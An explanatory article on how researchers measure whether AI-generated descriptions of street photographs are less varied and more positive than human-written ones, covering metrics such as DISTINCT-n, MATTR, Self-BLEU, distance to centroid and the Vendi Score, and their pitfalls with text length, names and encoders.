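# Why AI-written descriptions are less varied and more positive than human ones

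## What does it mean to say that model descriptions are compressed?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to produce text by predicting the next word across large amounts of writing. A vision-language model also accepts images, so it can caption a photograph, describe a picture to a blind user or summarise what a street looks like. When researchers compare such descriptions with ones that people wrote, they often find that the model texts resemble one another more than the human texts do, and that they sound more favourable. Compression refers to the loss of variety, so a set of model texts is compressed if it is less varied than the human set it is compared with. Some well-known results on uniform model output include no comparison with human texts, so they cannot show compression in this sense.

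Five people might each comment on a photograph of an ordinary terraced street on a wet day. One remembers that the corner shop used to be a bakery. Another complains about two vans on the pavement. A third notes only that the view looks north towards the church. The fourth mentions a smashed bus shelter, and the fifth finds the street dull apart from the window boxes. A vision-language model might describe the same picture as a quiet residential street lined with brick houses, where parked vehicles and flower boxes add to a calm and welcoming character.

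The invented example combines three claims. The people talk about different things, so their texts vary widely in meaning. They also share very little vocabulary, so their texts vary in wording. And three of them complain about the street where the model calls it welcoming, which is a difference in tone. These features don't always occur together. Five neighbours might all complain about the vans in very different words, and estate agents' brochures can cover subjects as different as drains and sunsets while staying positive throughout.

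*Culturally uneven urban perception in large language models* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared three models' descriptions of 1,000 street photographs with those written by the people who contributed the photographs to Geograph, a volunteer archive that aims to document every square kilometre of Great Britain and Ireland. The human descriptions varied more in meaning and wording and were less positive. The comparison is not perfectly even, because the study asked the models for one paragraph of 55 to 75 words on visible features, and the contributors had no such instruction.

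### Turning the claims into numbers

To compare meanings, researchers pass each text through an encoder, a smaller model that turns it into an embedding: a list of several hundred numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. Texts with similar meanings get arrows that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity compares two arrows *a* and *b* by the angle between them:

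cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

A cosine similarity of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are at a right angle. "The bakery has shut" and "the bread shop closed down" should have a high similarity although they share almost no words. Cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity. A set of texts varies widely in meaning if its embeddings are, on average, far from their mean.

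Variety in wording can be measured without an encoder, using a score called DISTINCT-n. This is the number of different n-grams in a set of texts divided by the total number of n-grams. An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words, so "a quiet residential street" contains three 2-grams: "a quiet", "quiet residential" and "residential street". To measure tone, a classifier or a word list is used to give each text a sentiment score from negative to positive.

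The way a model chooses words affects all of these scores. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely word, so the same picture and prompt produce almost the same text each time. At temperature 1, it draws words in proportion to their probabilities.

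The public also rarely uses a model straight after pretraining. Pretraining on large amounts of text produces a base model, which only continues whatever text it is given. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers fine-tune it on example answers, train it on judgements about which of two answers is better, and often add reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. Any of these stages might make the model's outputs less varied, so *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) measures variety after each one.

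### Variety within a text and between texts

Model descriptions are compressed when there is little variety between texts. If a model described every street in a country with the same sixty words, none of them used twice within the text, each description would be as varied as possible internally, but there would be no variety between descriptions. Much confusion comes from using evidence about variety within texts to judge compression.

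Models can score well on variety within a single text. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) compares 120 model texts with 240 human ones. One of its measures is a type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, averaged over a window that slides along the text to avoid penalizing long texts. The models averaged 42.99 and the people 38.49 on the paper's scale. People also repeated words at close range more often, with a score of 16.39 against the models' 6.87. These results leave open whether model descriptions are compressed, because all 120 model texts could avoid repetition and still closely resemble one another.

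Van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen (2018) point out in *Measuring the Diversity of Automatic Image Descriptions* that diversity is a property of a collection of descriptions and can't be judged from a single one. The model wrote only one description of the imagined street, so we would need more texts before we could call its output uniform.

### Four kinds of text set

The source of the extra texts matters a great deal. Berger, Stanovsky and colleagues (2025), in *Surveying the Landscape of Image Captioning Evaluation*, catalogued 71 automatic metrics for image captions and noted that all the diversity metrics take a set of captions as input. The set may cover a whole test collection, a group of similar images or one image. Comparisons between models and people use four arrangements.

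A study can show one describer many scenes and check whether the descriptions vary as much as the scenes do. *What Words Keep of a Place* (2026) gives an example from work that used generated descriptions to match street-level pictures to satellite pictures of the same place. The word "building" appeared in more than 90% of the descriptions, and descriptions of two unrelated places were often as similar as descriptions of the same place from the ground and from above. This makes it very hard to identify a place from its description, but it doesn't establish compression, because there were no human descriptions for comparison and most city streets do contain buildings.

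A study can also show one scene to many describers, as with the five people on the wet street, so that any differences between the descriptions come from the describers. Berger and colleagues print an image whose valid captions share no content words. *VEGAS* (2026) covers 332 video clips, each with captions from several people, and finds that captions by Google's Gemini model lie close to the centre of the human captions and cover little of their range.

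In a third arrangement, one model answers the same request repeatedly at a temperature above 0. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) drew 50 answers from each model for each of 100 open-ended requests, at temperature 1. The average cosine similarity among the 50 answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases.

The remaining option is to give several models the same request. Jiang and colleagues also tried this, and found average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82 for answers from different models. When asked for a short description of a range of slim, boldly designed iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, made by companies in different countries, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

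The four measures don't all capture a single quantity, the model's diversity. At temperature 0, a model asked fifty times to describe one street writes practically the same text each time, so its repeated-sampling score is as low as it can go. The same model may still write fifty quite different texts about fifty different streets. A higher temperature would make the descriptions of the one street more varied, but it might not add variety across the fifty streets if the model keeps calling every one of them quiet and residential.

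What counts as a high similarity score also depends on whether the texts answer the same request. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined the results of Jiang and colleagues and pointed out that answers to one request are bound to look alike in embedding space because they share a topic, vocabulary and format. Answers to unrelated requests had a median similarity of about 0.11. Answers to the same request that expressed different ideas had a median of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. A similarity of 0.7 is therefore unremarkable for two answers to one question, though it would be alarming for descriptions of two unrelated scenes. This does not account for all of the similarity, because the original same-request pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as the different-idea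 pairs. Nobody collected human answers to the same requests, so it is unknown how similar those would have been.

In the Geograph study, each model is a single describer, while the human texts come from many contributors (the researchers limited how many any one author could supply). The human variation therefore reflects differences between writers as well as between places, and one contributor describing all 1,000 scenes might look much more uniform. Sampling a model repeatedly still compares one model with many people. *Naming, Describing, and Quantifying Visual Objects in Humans and LLMs* (Testoni, Sprott and Pezzelle, 2024) sampled each of three older models 20 times per image and compared the results with the choices of many different people, who might call the same object a chair, a sofa, a couch or an armchair. The models matched the human pattern moderately well for object names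 and colours but failed for words such as "few" and "most". The researchers conceded that one model is unlikely to mimic the variability of a crowd. A closer comparison would be with one person describing the same picture 20 times, but ordinary caption datasets don't include this.

Pooling text from several models does not necessarily increase variety in the way that pooling text from several people might. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) measures the variety of grammatical constructions in news text by Shannon entropy, which is higher when a text uses many constructions in even proportions. Human news scored 3.342, and the individual models scored between 3.221 and 3.284. The pooled model output scored 3.265, below the best single model, because pooling added a few rare constructions but many more copies of the common ones. On vocabulary,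 all but one of the models in the same study scored above the human writers. The finding about grammar in news may not hold for captions.

### Earlier captioning systems

Even before chatbots, people suspected that machines describe pictures generically, and two results from that period are still often cited, though both are now dated. In 2018, van Miltenburg and colleagues collected the output of nine captioning systems on MS COCO, a set of everyday photographs with five human captions each. The systems used between 598 and 2,611 different words, while people used about 9,200. The systems' type-token ratios, computed over stretches of 1,000 words, ranged from 0.14 to 0.24, compared with 0.32 for people. For six of the nine systems, roughly half the captions repeated a training caption word for word.

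Four years later, *What's in a Caption?* (Chan, Myers and colleagues, 2022) showed why the field's scores had done little to discourage this. Standard accuracy metrics count the phrases that a caption shares with a set of human reference captions. The researchers held out one human caption at a time and scored it against the other captions of the same picture. On MS COCO, the human captions averaged 0.152 on BLEU@4, a metric based on runs of up to four words, while a leading system scored 0.410. Bland captions score higher because they share a little wording with most of the references, whereas specific ones share almost none. For a cookery clip with 20 human captions, "a woman describing a noodle dish in a white bowl" scored 0.978, against an average of about 0.40 for the captions of that clip. On one video dataset, reusing a few dozen well-chosen training captions was enough to match the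 best systems' scores.

Current models use different technology from those of 2018, and the gap in vocabulary found then has largely closed. In *Surprisal reveals diversity gaps in image captioning*, Ilinykh and Dobnik (2025) gave five recent models the original MS COCO instructions. For a picture of a crowded desk, one person had written "The two monitors are sitting among the laptops", while GPT-4o wrote a paragraph that mentioned the headphones, the mice and the white car on one of the screens. At temperature 0, four of the five models had type-token ratios between 0.38 and 0.46, and the fifth had 0.27, compared with 0.28 for the human captions.

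Even this reversal depends on which texts are compared. The human figure pools five captions per image, and people who describe the same image repeat its nouns. Pooling the five models' captions in the same way lowers their score to 0.29, from a length-weighted average of about 0.36 when each model is scored separately. Caption length also matters. A thousand words contain nearly a hundred human captions but only about 28 GPT-4o captions, so GPT-4o's score depends much more on repetition within each caption and much less on differences between captions.

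## How does DISTINCT-n measure variety of wording, and when does it mislead?

DISTINCT-n comes from research on early neural chatbots, which gave dull replies. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) tested a standard system on film dialogue and found that four stock replies, including "I don't know" and "Oh my god", made up 32% of its output. They proposed a different way of choosing replies. To measure whether it helped, they counted the different words and the different two-word sequences across all the replies, then divided each count by the total number of words. On Twitter conversations, the two-word score rose from 0.107 for the standard system to 0.270 for the new one.

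Most later work divides by the total number of n-grams instead.

The descriptions "a quiet street with parked cars" and "a quiet street with tall trees" each contain five 2-grams, or bigrams, for a total of ten. Three bigrams ("a quiet", "quiet street" and "street with") occur in both, so there are only seven different bigrams and DISTINCT-2 is 7/10, or 0.7.

The original definition would divide the seven bigrams by twelve words and give 0.58. A related score in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) joins all the texts into one string before counting. Here that would add the bigram "cars a" and give 8/11, or about 0.73. These differences matter little if a study scores human and AI texts the same way, but they are a good reason not to compare DISTINCT-2 values across papers.

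### Pooled scores and averaged scores

Neither street description repeats a bigram internally, so each scores 1 and their average is also 1. Only a pooled score can detect compression. Pooling the two texts lowers the score to 0.7. If a model gave the first description for a thousand different pictures, the average would still be 1, but the pooled score would be 5/5,000, or 0.001.

Researchers also compute DISTINCT-n on single texts to catch models that get stuck repeating themselves. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) defines a repetition score as 1 minus the share of distinct n-grams within one text.

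*SPA* (2026) uses an intermediate approach. Models rewrite each source article many times, and the study scores the 105 rewritings of each article as one pool, then averages the scores over five articles. This measures how differently a method can retell one article. It doesn't count differences between articles, which is sensible for that study but would be wrong for a model that describes a thousand streets.

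### Longer texts get lower scores

The biggest problem with DISTINCT-n is that it falls as the amount of text grows. Every additional word adds to the total, but only a word that hasn't appeared before adds to the count of different words, and common words appear early. The effect is visible even in the two street descriptions, where all ten bigrams together score 0.7 but five drawn at random score 0.87 on average, because a small sample often includes only one copy of a repeated bigram.

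Suppose that the number of different bigrams grows as *N* to the power 0.8, where *N* is the total number of bigrams. DISTINCT-2 is then proportional to *N* to the power −0.2. Tripling the length lowers the score by about 20% (3 to the power −0.2 is about 0.80), although the writing has not changed. If a thousand people's 20-word captions scored 0.60, 60-word captions by the same people would score about 0.48. The exponent of 0.8 is only an illustration, and a lower one would make the drop larger. With an exponent of 0.7, it would be about 28%.

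Li and colleagues divided by the total number of words "to avoid favoring long sentences", but this penalizes long texts, because the number of different n-grams grows more slowly than the number of words. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, note that psychologists met this problem in the 1940s, when they used the same ratio to assess children's speech and it fell as a child talked more. They tested the metric on sets of 2,000 sentences at each of several lengths. Some sets came from film subtitles and others from an artificial distribution in which the probability of each word never changed. The score fell steeply with length in both cases, and in the artificial text only length could have caused the fall.

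Text length affects DISTINCT-n enough to reverse a comparison between people and models. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* compares 500 news articles with summaries by six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. One of its scores is the sum of DISTINCT-1 through DISTINCT-4, so the maximum is 4. The articles averaged 452 words and scored 2.637. The models' summaries averaged between 55 and 133 words and scored between 2.673 and 3.124, so the articles appeared less varied than every model's summaries. But the first three sentences of the same articles, averaging 76 words, scored 3.041.

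The study also measures repetition with gzip, a program that compresses files by exploiting repeated strings. The more repetitive a text is, the higher the ratio of its original size to its compressed size. At full length, the articles had a ratio of 2.615, which made them more repetitive than five of the six models' summaries. After the researchers cut each article and its summaries to the length of the shortest summary, the articles scored 2.268 and the models' summaries scored between 2.287 and 2.96. The articles now looked more varied than every model's summaries, though only slightly more varied than GPT-4's.

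### Sampling texts and sampling words

Random sampling can correct for unequal amounts of text, but only if the samples contain equal numbers of words (or n-grams) rather than equal numbers of texts.

If human captions have 20 words and model captions have 60, a sample of 100 captions from each side contains 2,000 human words and 6,000 model words. The model sample is still three times as long, so the 20% penalty remains, and repeating the draw a thousand times would only give a more precise estimate of the biased score. Zhao and colleagues, who found a DISTINCT-2 of 0.686 for people and 0.337 to 0.392 for models on street scenes, also resampled by number of descriptions. Their resampling shows that the gap doesn't depend on which descriptions happened to be in the set, but it can't show how much of the gap comes from length.

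Drawing 2,000 words from each side removes the difference in total length, but GPT-4o's 2,000 words come from only about 33 captions, compared with 100 human captions. Cutting every caption to the same length and using the same number from each side avoids this smaller problem. *SPA* does this by discarding texts under 100 words and keeping the first 100 words of the rest.

Truncation also has drawbacks. It ignores repetition towards the end of long texts, and it may discard many short human texts. Because it compares only the openings, it would underrate the variety of a model's captions if they all started with the same formula and then became more specific. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* adds that researchers have to recompute all the scores whenever a new source with shorter texts joins the comparison, and they may not have the other texts.

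### Correcting for length with a formula

Liu and colleagues proposed Expectation-Adjusted Distinct, which keeps all the text. It divides the number of different words by the number expected in random text of the same length, rather than by the total number of words.

Suppose a vocabulary has *V* words and every word is equally likely. The chance that one draw misses a particular word is (*V* − 1)/*V*. The chance that all *N* draws miss it is that fraction to the power *N*, so the chance that the word appears at least once is 1 minus the result. Adding this up over all *V* words gives the expected number of different words. If *D* is the number actually observed, then:

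EAD = *D* / (*V* × [1 − ((*V* − 1)/*V*)^*N*])

Liu and colleagues recommend a common vocabulary size such as 30,522, which is that of the language model BERT. With that value, random text of 20,000 words should contain about 14,700 different words, and random text of 60,000 words about 26,200. Tripling the length therefore multiplies the denominator by only 1.8, compared with 3 in DISTINCT-1.

The formula's weakness is that it assumes all words are equally likely. Real writers use "the" constantly and "portcullis" almost never, so real text starts to repeat words much sooner than random text. At 2,000 words, the formula expects about 1,936 different words, so the corrected score is almost identical to DISTINCT-1. Small caption sets therefore get hardly any correction, even though length already affects their scores. The problem is worse for bigrams, because if *V* is the number of possible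 word pairs, it exceeds 900 million and the correction becomes negligible for any realistic set of descriptions.

Liu and colleagues tested the corrected score on ten dialogue systems, with crowdworkers rating the variety of small groups of replies. Correcting the score raised its correlation with the ratings from 0.67 to 0.70 on one dataset and from 0.56 to 0.60 on the other, which are small gains across only ten systems. The raters were also told not to count different words, because new words are harder to add in longer sentences, which is roughly the adjustment that the formula makes. On Twitter data, the corrected score still fell as length increased. It is better than the uncorrected score for large collections of single words, but it assumes that all words are equally likely. Comparing samples of equal length avoids that assumption.

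### Moving windows and overlap between texts

The sliding-window score in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* is called the moving-average type-token ratio, or MATTR. That study set the window at 50 words, so the score averages the type-token ratios of words 1 to 50, words 2 to 51, and so on to the end of the text.

Covington's *MATTR User Manual* (2007) suggests windows of 100 words or fewer for detecting repetition and larger ones for estimating the size of a writer's vocabulary.

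MATTR measures repetition at close range, so it can miss compression completely. Suppose a model gives every picture the same 60-word caption, in which no word appears twice. In a thousand copies joined end to end, each word recurs only after 60 words, so no 50-word window contains a repetition and MATTR is 1, the maximum. DISTINCT-1 for the same captions is 0.001.

The position of words also affects the score, as Bestgen shows with artificial texts in *Estimating Lexical Diversity Using the Moving Average Type-Token Ratio (MATTR)*. With a three-word window, "a r r r r" scores 0.44 and "r r a r r" scores 0.67, because the "a" falls into one window in the first sequence and all three in the second. In a 200-word artificial text, moving a block of 48 unrepeated words from one end to the middle raised the score from 0.176 to 0.338. To score a text as a whole, Bestgen prefers HD-D, the average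 type-token ratio of all the samples of a given number of words that could be drawn from the text. This is the same idea as subsampling by words, but the average is calculated exactly instead of estimated from random draws.

Self-BLEU measures the overlap between texts more directly. Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, turned the accuracy metric BLEU into a measure of variety by scoring each text in a set against all the others and averaging the results. A high Self-BLEU therefore means low variety. In the street example, each description shares 4 of its 6 words, 3 of its 5 bigrams, 2 of its 4 three-word sequences and 1 of its 3 four-word sequences with the other. BLEU takes the geometric mean of these fractions, which is about 0.51. (It also penalizes texts that are shorter than their references, but these two are equally long.)

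Self-BLEU depends heavily on its settings. One system that Zhu and colleagues trained on photograph captions scored 0.916 when they counted sequences of up to two words and 0.408 when they counted up to five. The number of texts also affects the score, since a larger set offers more chances of a match, and *Generative Adversarial Networks for text using word2vec intermediaries* (2019) notes that the original paper leaves this number unclear. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* finds that Self-BLEU has the advantage of correlating only weakly with text length. But it compares texts in pairs, and on summaries of different news stories nearly all its scores lie between 0 and 0.05, so the scores for human and model summaries can differ only slightly. It is also slow to calculate, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of texts.

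### Names, typing errors and random words

All these scores count any new string as variety. If one writer ends two captions with "in Ludlow" and "in Whitby", the names create new bigrams even if the rest of the wording is identical. This can raise the human scores for the street scenes, because the Geograph contributors were free to name villages and roads, while the models were prompted not to identify the exact location.

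Typing errors have the same effect. If the second street description read "a quiet stret with tall trees", the bigrams "quiet stret" and "stret with" would both be new. The set would then have nine different bigrams out of ten, raising DISTINCT-2 from 0.7 to 0.9. People make more spelling mistakes than current models do, so uncorrected human text scores slightly higher than its variety of wording warrants.

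Random words score highest. Text drawn evenly from the whole vocabulary would score about 1 on Expectation-Adjusted Distinct, because the formula uses random text as its standard. Real systems can show a weaker form of this effect. In *Condition-Transforming Variational AutoEncoder for Conversation Response Generation* (2019), the least fluent systems had the highest distinct-word scores, and the researchers suggest that poor fluency may have caused this. Li and colleagues compared their system with two based on machine translation, which had higher two-word scores (0.351 and 0.358, against 0.270). Human judges, told to favour the more specific reply, still preferred Li and colleagues' system to both.

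One way to check whether names and misspellings explain a difference in variety is to replace every word with its part of speech before measuring repetition, so that Ludlow and Whitby both become proper nouns. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* does this on texts of equal length, using the gzip compression ratio, which is higher for more repetitive text. Human news summaries had a ratio of 5.179, and the six models' summaries had ratios between 5.376 and 5.627. In a second news collection, the ratio was 5.314 for people and 5.425 to 5.737 for the models. The models' sentence patterns were more repetitive in both collections, and unusual words can't explain the difference.

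Counting words cannot show whether two texts mean the same thing. When Li and colleagues added a technique that favours replies unlike one another, the wording became more varied but the meaning did not. For example, the system offered "I haven't a clue" alongside "I don't know". The two replies share no bigrams, so together they score a perfect 1 on DISTINCT-2.

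## How does distance to a centroid measure variety of meaning?

Distance to centroid measures how widely a set of texts is spread in meaning. It relies on an encoder, which, unlike DISTINCT-2, should treat "I haven't a clue" and "I don't know" as similar. The researcher embeds every text, averages the embeddings into a single vector (the centroid) and calculates the cosine distance from each embedding to the centroid. The score is the mean of these distances. It is 0 if all the embeddings are identical, and it rises as they point in more varied directions.

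The score is closely related to the average similarity between pairs of texts. Suppose that the embeddings *e*₁, ..., *e*ₙ all have length 1, as they do by default with many encoders. Call their average *m* and the length of that average *R*. The cosine similarity between a text and the centroid is then (*e*ᵢ · *m*)/*R*. Averaging over all the texts turns *e*ᵢ into *m*, so:

mean similarity to centroid = (*m* · *m*)/*R* = *R*²/*R* = *R*

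distance to centroid = 1 − *R*

Multiplying out *m* · *m* gives the dot product of every embedding with every other embedding and with itself, divided by *n*²:

*R*² = (1/*n*²) Σᵢ Σⱼ *e*ᵢ · *e*ⱼ

For vectors of length 1, the dot product is the cosine similarity. *R*² is therefore the mean pairwise similarity, including each text's similarity of 1 to itself. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proves an equivalent result for the sentences of a document and their average.

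For example, two embeddings at an angle of 60 degrees have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Their centroid lies halfway between them, 30 degrees from each, so each embedding's similarity to the centroid is 0.87 and its distance is 0.13. The four pairwise similarities, including each embedding compared with itself, are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. Their average is 0.75, and the square root of 0.75 is also 0.87.

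### Converting published scores

On the Geograph pictures, Zhao and colleagues reported a distance to centroid of 0.734 for the human descriptions and 0.391 to 0.418 for the three models. These numbers are hard to picture, but the conversion makes them more concrete:

| Descriptions | Distance to centroid | *R* | Mean pairwise similarity (*R*²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.734 | 0.266 | 0.07 |
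| Least varied model | 0.391 | 0.609 | 0.37 |
| Most varied model | 0.418 | 0.582 | 0.34 |

With 1,000 texts in each set, leaving out the self-pairs changes the similarities by less than 0.001.

Whether 0.07 is low depends on how similar unrelated texts are under the same encoder, all-mpnet-base-v2 (mpnet for short). *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) gives two baselines. Random pairs of comments from two political forums on Reddit had an average similarity of 0.111, and random pairs of answers from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange had 0.02. The human descriptions fall between these values, so two of them are about as dissimilar as two random comments from the political forums, even though they all describe places in Britain and Ireland. The model descriptions are much more similar to each other.

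The conversion also shows that the size of the gap depends on the measure. The human score is about 1.8 times the model scores when measured by distance to the centroid. Mean pairwise distance (1 minus mean pairwise similarity) would be 0.93 for people and 0.63 to 0.66 for the models, a ratio of only 1.4 or 1.5 from the same embeddings. I would therefore not read much into a claim that human texts are "almost twice as diverse". The sets rank in the same order on both measures, as long as they contain equal numbers of texts.

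Sets of texts should be equal in size when their scores are compared, because the average includes each text's similarity to itself, which lowers the distance more in small sets. Five unrelated texts, with a similarity of 0 for every pair, have an *R*² of 1/5 and a distance to centroid of 0.55. A thousand such texts have a distance of 0.97. Scores from a study with five captions per picture are therefore not comparable with scores from a study that pools a thousand descriptions.

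The name also causes some confusion. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) lists 21 embedding-based measures, including one that takes the 90th percentile of the distances to the centroid instead of their mean. The conversion doesn't work for that version.

### Different patterns with the same average

Distance to centroid reduces a set of embeddings to the length of one vector, so very different sets can get the same score. If twelve embeddings point to the twelve hour marks on a clock face, they cancel out and *R* is 0. *R* is also 0 if six of them point to twelve o'clock and the other six to six o'clock, although that set contains only two different texts instead of twelve. The cosine with a vector of length 0 is undefined, but 1 − *R* gives 1 in both cases.

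A clumped set can even score higher than a spread-out one. In *Measuring Diversity*, Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024) place 16 points in a square and calculate the average straight-line distance between pairs. With four points stacked on each corner, the average is 0.91, the highest possible. Points spread across the square, which most people would call more diverse, average 0.71.

Another weakness is that the score barely rises as an already varied set becomes more varied. Suppose a set consists of *k* equally large groups, with identical texts inside each group and no similarity between groups. The chance that two randomly drawn texts match is 1/*k*, so the distance to centroid is 1 − 1/√*k*. The score is 0.68 for ten groups, 0.86 for fifty and 0.90 for a hundred, so doubling the number of different texts from fifty to a hundred adds only 0.04.

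This probably helps explain why mean pairwise distance did poorly in a benchmark by Su and colleagues. They built sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences that differed in the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were divided among them, or how far apart the topics were, then checked whether each measure ranked the sets correctly. Several alternatives beat mean pairwise distance on all three tasks, and the researchers advise against using it. Their criticism applies equally to distance to centroid, because the two measures always rank sets of the same size in the same order.

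I don't think this undermines the Geograph result. The benchmark tests whether a measure can detect fairly subtle changes, such as going from 40 topics to 50, while the gap between similarities of 0.07 and 0.34 is large. The ranking of measures also depended on the encoder, and mean pairwise distance did reasonably well on the first two tasks with one of the other encoders. But a study that finds no difference in distance to centroid may have missed a real difference in variety.

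### Nearest neighbours and the Vendi Score

Two other measures help to distinguish such patterns. Nearest-neighbour similarity is the average of each text's similarity to the most similar other text in the set. It detects near-copies, which have little effect on the overall average if they are scattered among many unrelated texts. Zhao and colleagues found higher nearest-neighbour similarity in the model descriptions than in the human ones, so a typical model description has a closer match in its set than a typical human description does.

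Adding up nearest-neighbour distances ignores everything except each text's closest match. Mironov and Prokhorenkova compare 15 identical points plus one slightly apart with eight well-separated pairs of duplicates. The first set scores 0.1 and the second scores 0, even though the second is clearly more varied. Like Self-BLEU, the measure also depends on the number of texts.

The Vendi Score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted from ecology, estimates how many different texts a set effectively contains. Ecologists count species in a similar way: a forest with ten equally common species has an effective number of ten, but if one species makes up nearly the whole forest, the number is close to one. Texts don't come sorted into species, so the Vendi Score works from their similarities. It takes the *n* × *n* table of pairwise similarities, divides it by *n* and finds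 its eigenvalues λ₁, ..., λₙ. With embeddings, each eigenvalue is the share of the set that lies along one of several perpendicular directions, and the shares add up to 1. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

If all the texts are identical, one eigenvalue is 1 and the rest are 0, so the score is 1. If *n* texts have no similarity to one another, every eigenvalue is 1/*n* and the score is *n*.

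The following invented sets of 500 texts show how the three measures differ:

| Set of 500 texts | Distance to centroid | Nearest-neighbour similarity | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One text, copied 500 times | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Two unrelated texts, 250 copies of each | 0.29 | 1 | 2 |
| 500 different texts, with a similarity of 0.5 for every pair | 0.29 | 0.5 | 44 |
| 500 unrelated texts | 0.96 | 0 | 500 |

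Distance to the centroid doesn't distinguish the second set from the third. The second might come from a model with one stock paragraph for towns and another for countryside, whereas the third is more like descriptions from 500 people who all mention the street but each add something of their own.

The Vendi Score also depends on whether features vary independently. Suppose that each description mentions either a cottage or a terrace and either sun or rain, and that each shared feature adds 0.5 to the similarity between two descriptions. If half the descriptions pair a cottage with sun and half pair a terrace with rain, the average similarity is 0.5 and the Vendi Score is 2. If all four combinations are equally common, the average similarity is still 0.5, but the Vendi Score is 2.8.

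Su, Velayuthan and colleagues (2026) show the difference in sensitivity on real text in *emb-diversity*, a paper introducing a software package for these measures. They took 1,000 short passages from news articles, then mixed in other sources while keeping the total at 1,000. Adding a fourth source raised the Vendi Score from 179 to 203, but raised mean pairwise distance only from 0.941 to 0.952.

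The Vendi Score can also give odd results. In the clock example with two opposite groups, it is 1, as if all twelve texts were identical, because opposite arrows lie along the same line. In a related example, Mironov and Prokhorenkova show that moving one of three points further from the other two can lower the score, from 1.941 to 1.916. Text embeddings rarely point in opposite directions, so this should matter little for descriptions. Researchers can also adjust how much weight the score gives to rare texts. Some versions respond more to rare items and others more to duplicates, according to *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023), so a study needs to state which version it used.

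### Distance is not disagreement

Embeddings mostly reflect a text's topic, and much less its claims, so a high distance to the centroid does not necessarily mean a wide range of opinions. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of two long sentences about grant funding that differ only in the words "very well". Their cosine similarity is 0.96. Negating one of the sentences, so that they contradict each other, raises it to 0.98.

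Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026) tested this more systematically in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*. They used encoders to search for arguments for or against a claim, with the desired side stated in the request. For the best of the three encoders, 39.7% of the results on one dataset were about the right claim but argued for the wrong side. Further training cut this to 2%, so the information about stance is recoverable, but ordinary encoders give it little weight.

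If two neighbours disagree about whether the vans on the pavement are a nuisance, their descriptions may still have very similar embeddings. A third neighbour's description, which says only that the view looks north towards the church, will be far from both, even though it contradicts neither. High dispersion among human descriptions of street scenes shows that people write about different things, but it could understate how much they disagree about any one of them.

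Place names probably also increase the distance. "Junction of Mill Lane and Church Street, Ludlow" has little in common with "The old quay at Whitby", even though both captions only identify a location. As with DISTINCT-2, this can raise the human score for the Geograph pictures. Replacing every name with a neutral placeholder and embedding the texts again would show how much of the human dispersion comes from names.

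### The effect of length

Text length can change embedding similarity even when the subject stays the same. Liu and Shu took 20,000 long Reddit comments and cut each to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words. With the BGE encoder, the mean pairwise similarity was 0.452 at 10 words and 0.612 at 150. With the mpnet encoder, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 and showed no steady trend.

Length alone is unlikely to explain the gap between human and model similarities in the Geograph comparison, which used mpnet. The gap is roughly 0.3, about ten times as much as mpnet's scores moved in the truncation test. However, the shortest human captions may score differently from 10-word fragments of long comments.

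A long text's content may matter more than its length. An encoder combines everything in a text into one vector, so the vector for a text about several subjects falls somewhere between them. Gao and colleagues tested this on sentences from scientific abstracts. Repeating each sentence ten times slightly reduced the mean pairwise distance between the embeddings. Joining each sentence to nine random ones reduced it about three times as much.

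A model's description of a street may cover the houses, the parked cars, the trees, the sky and the general mood. Paragraphs that mix the same subjects will have similar embeddings, while a person who mentions only the bus shelter gives the encoder a single subject. Some of the gap in variety between models and people may therefore come from asking the models for an overview. Asking people for the same kind of paragraph, or asking models for one remark about whatever seems most worth mentioning, would test this.

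Liu and Shu recommend checking for length effects with a placebo test that replaces each text with a random one of about the same length. They applied it to an apparent finding that conservative comments on Reddit had become more alike than liberal ones after late 2022. The random replacements reproduced 81% of the difference, so most of it came from changes in comment length.

### The choice of encoder

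The scale of distance to centroid depends on the encoder. Gao and colleagues embedded the same sentences with three popular encoders and found mean pairwise distances of about 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. These correspond to distances to centroid of about 0.55, 0.37 and 0.11, so a published score means little unless we know which encoder produced it.

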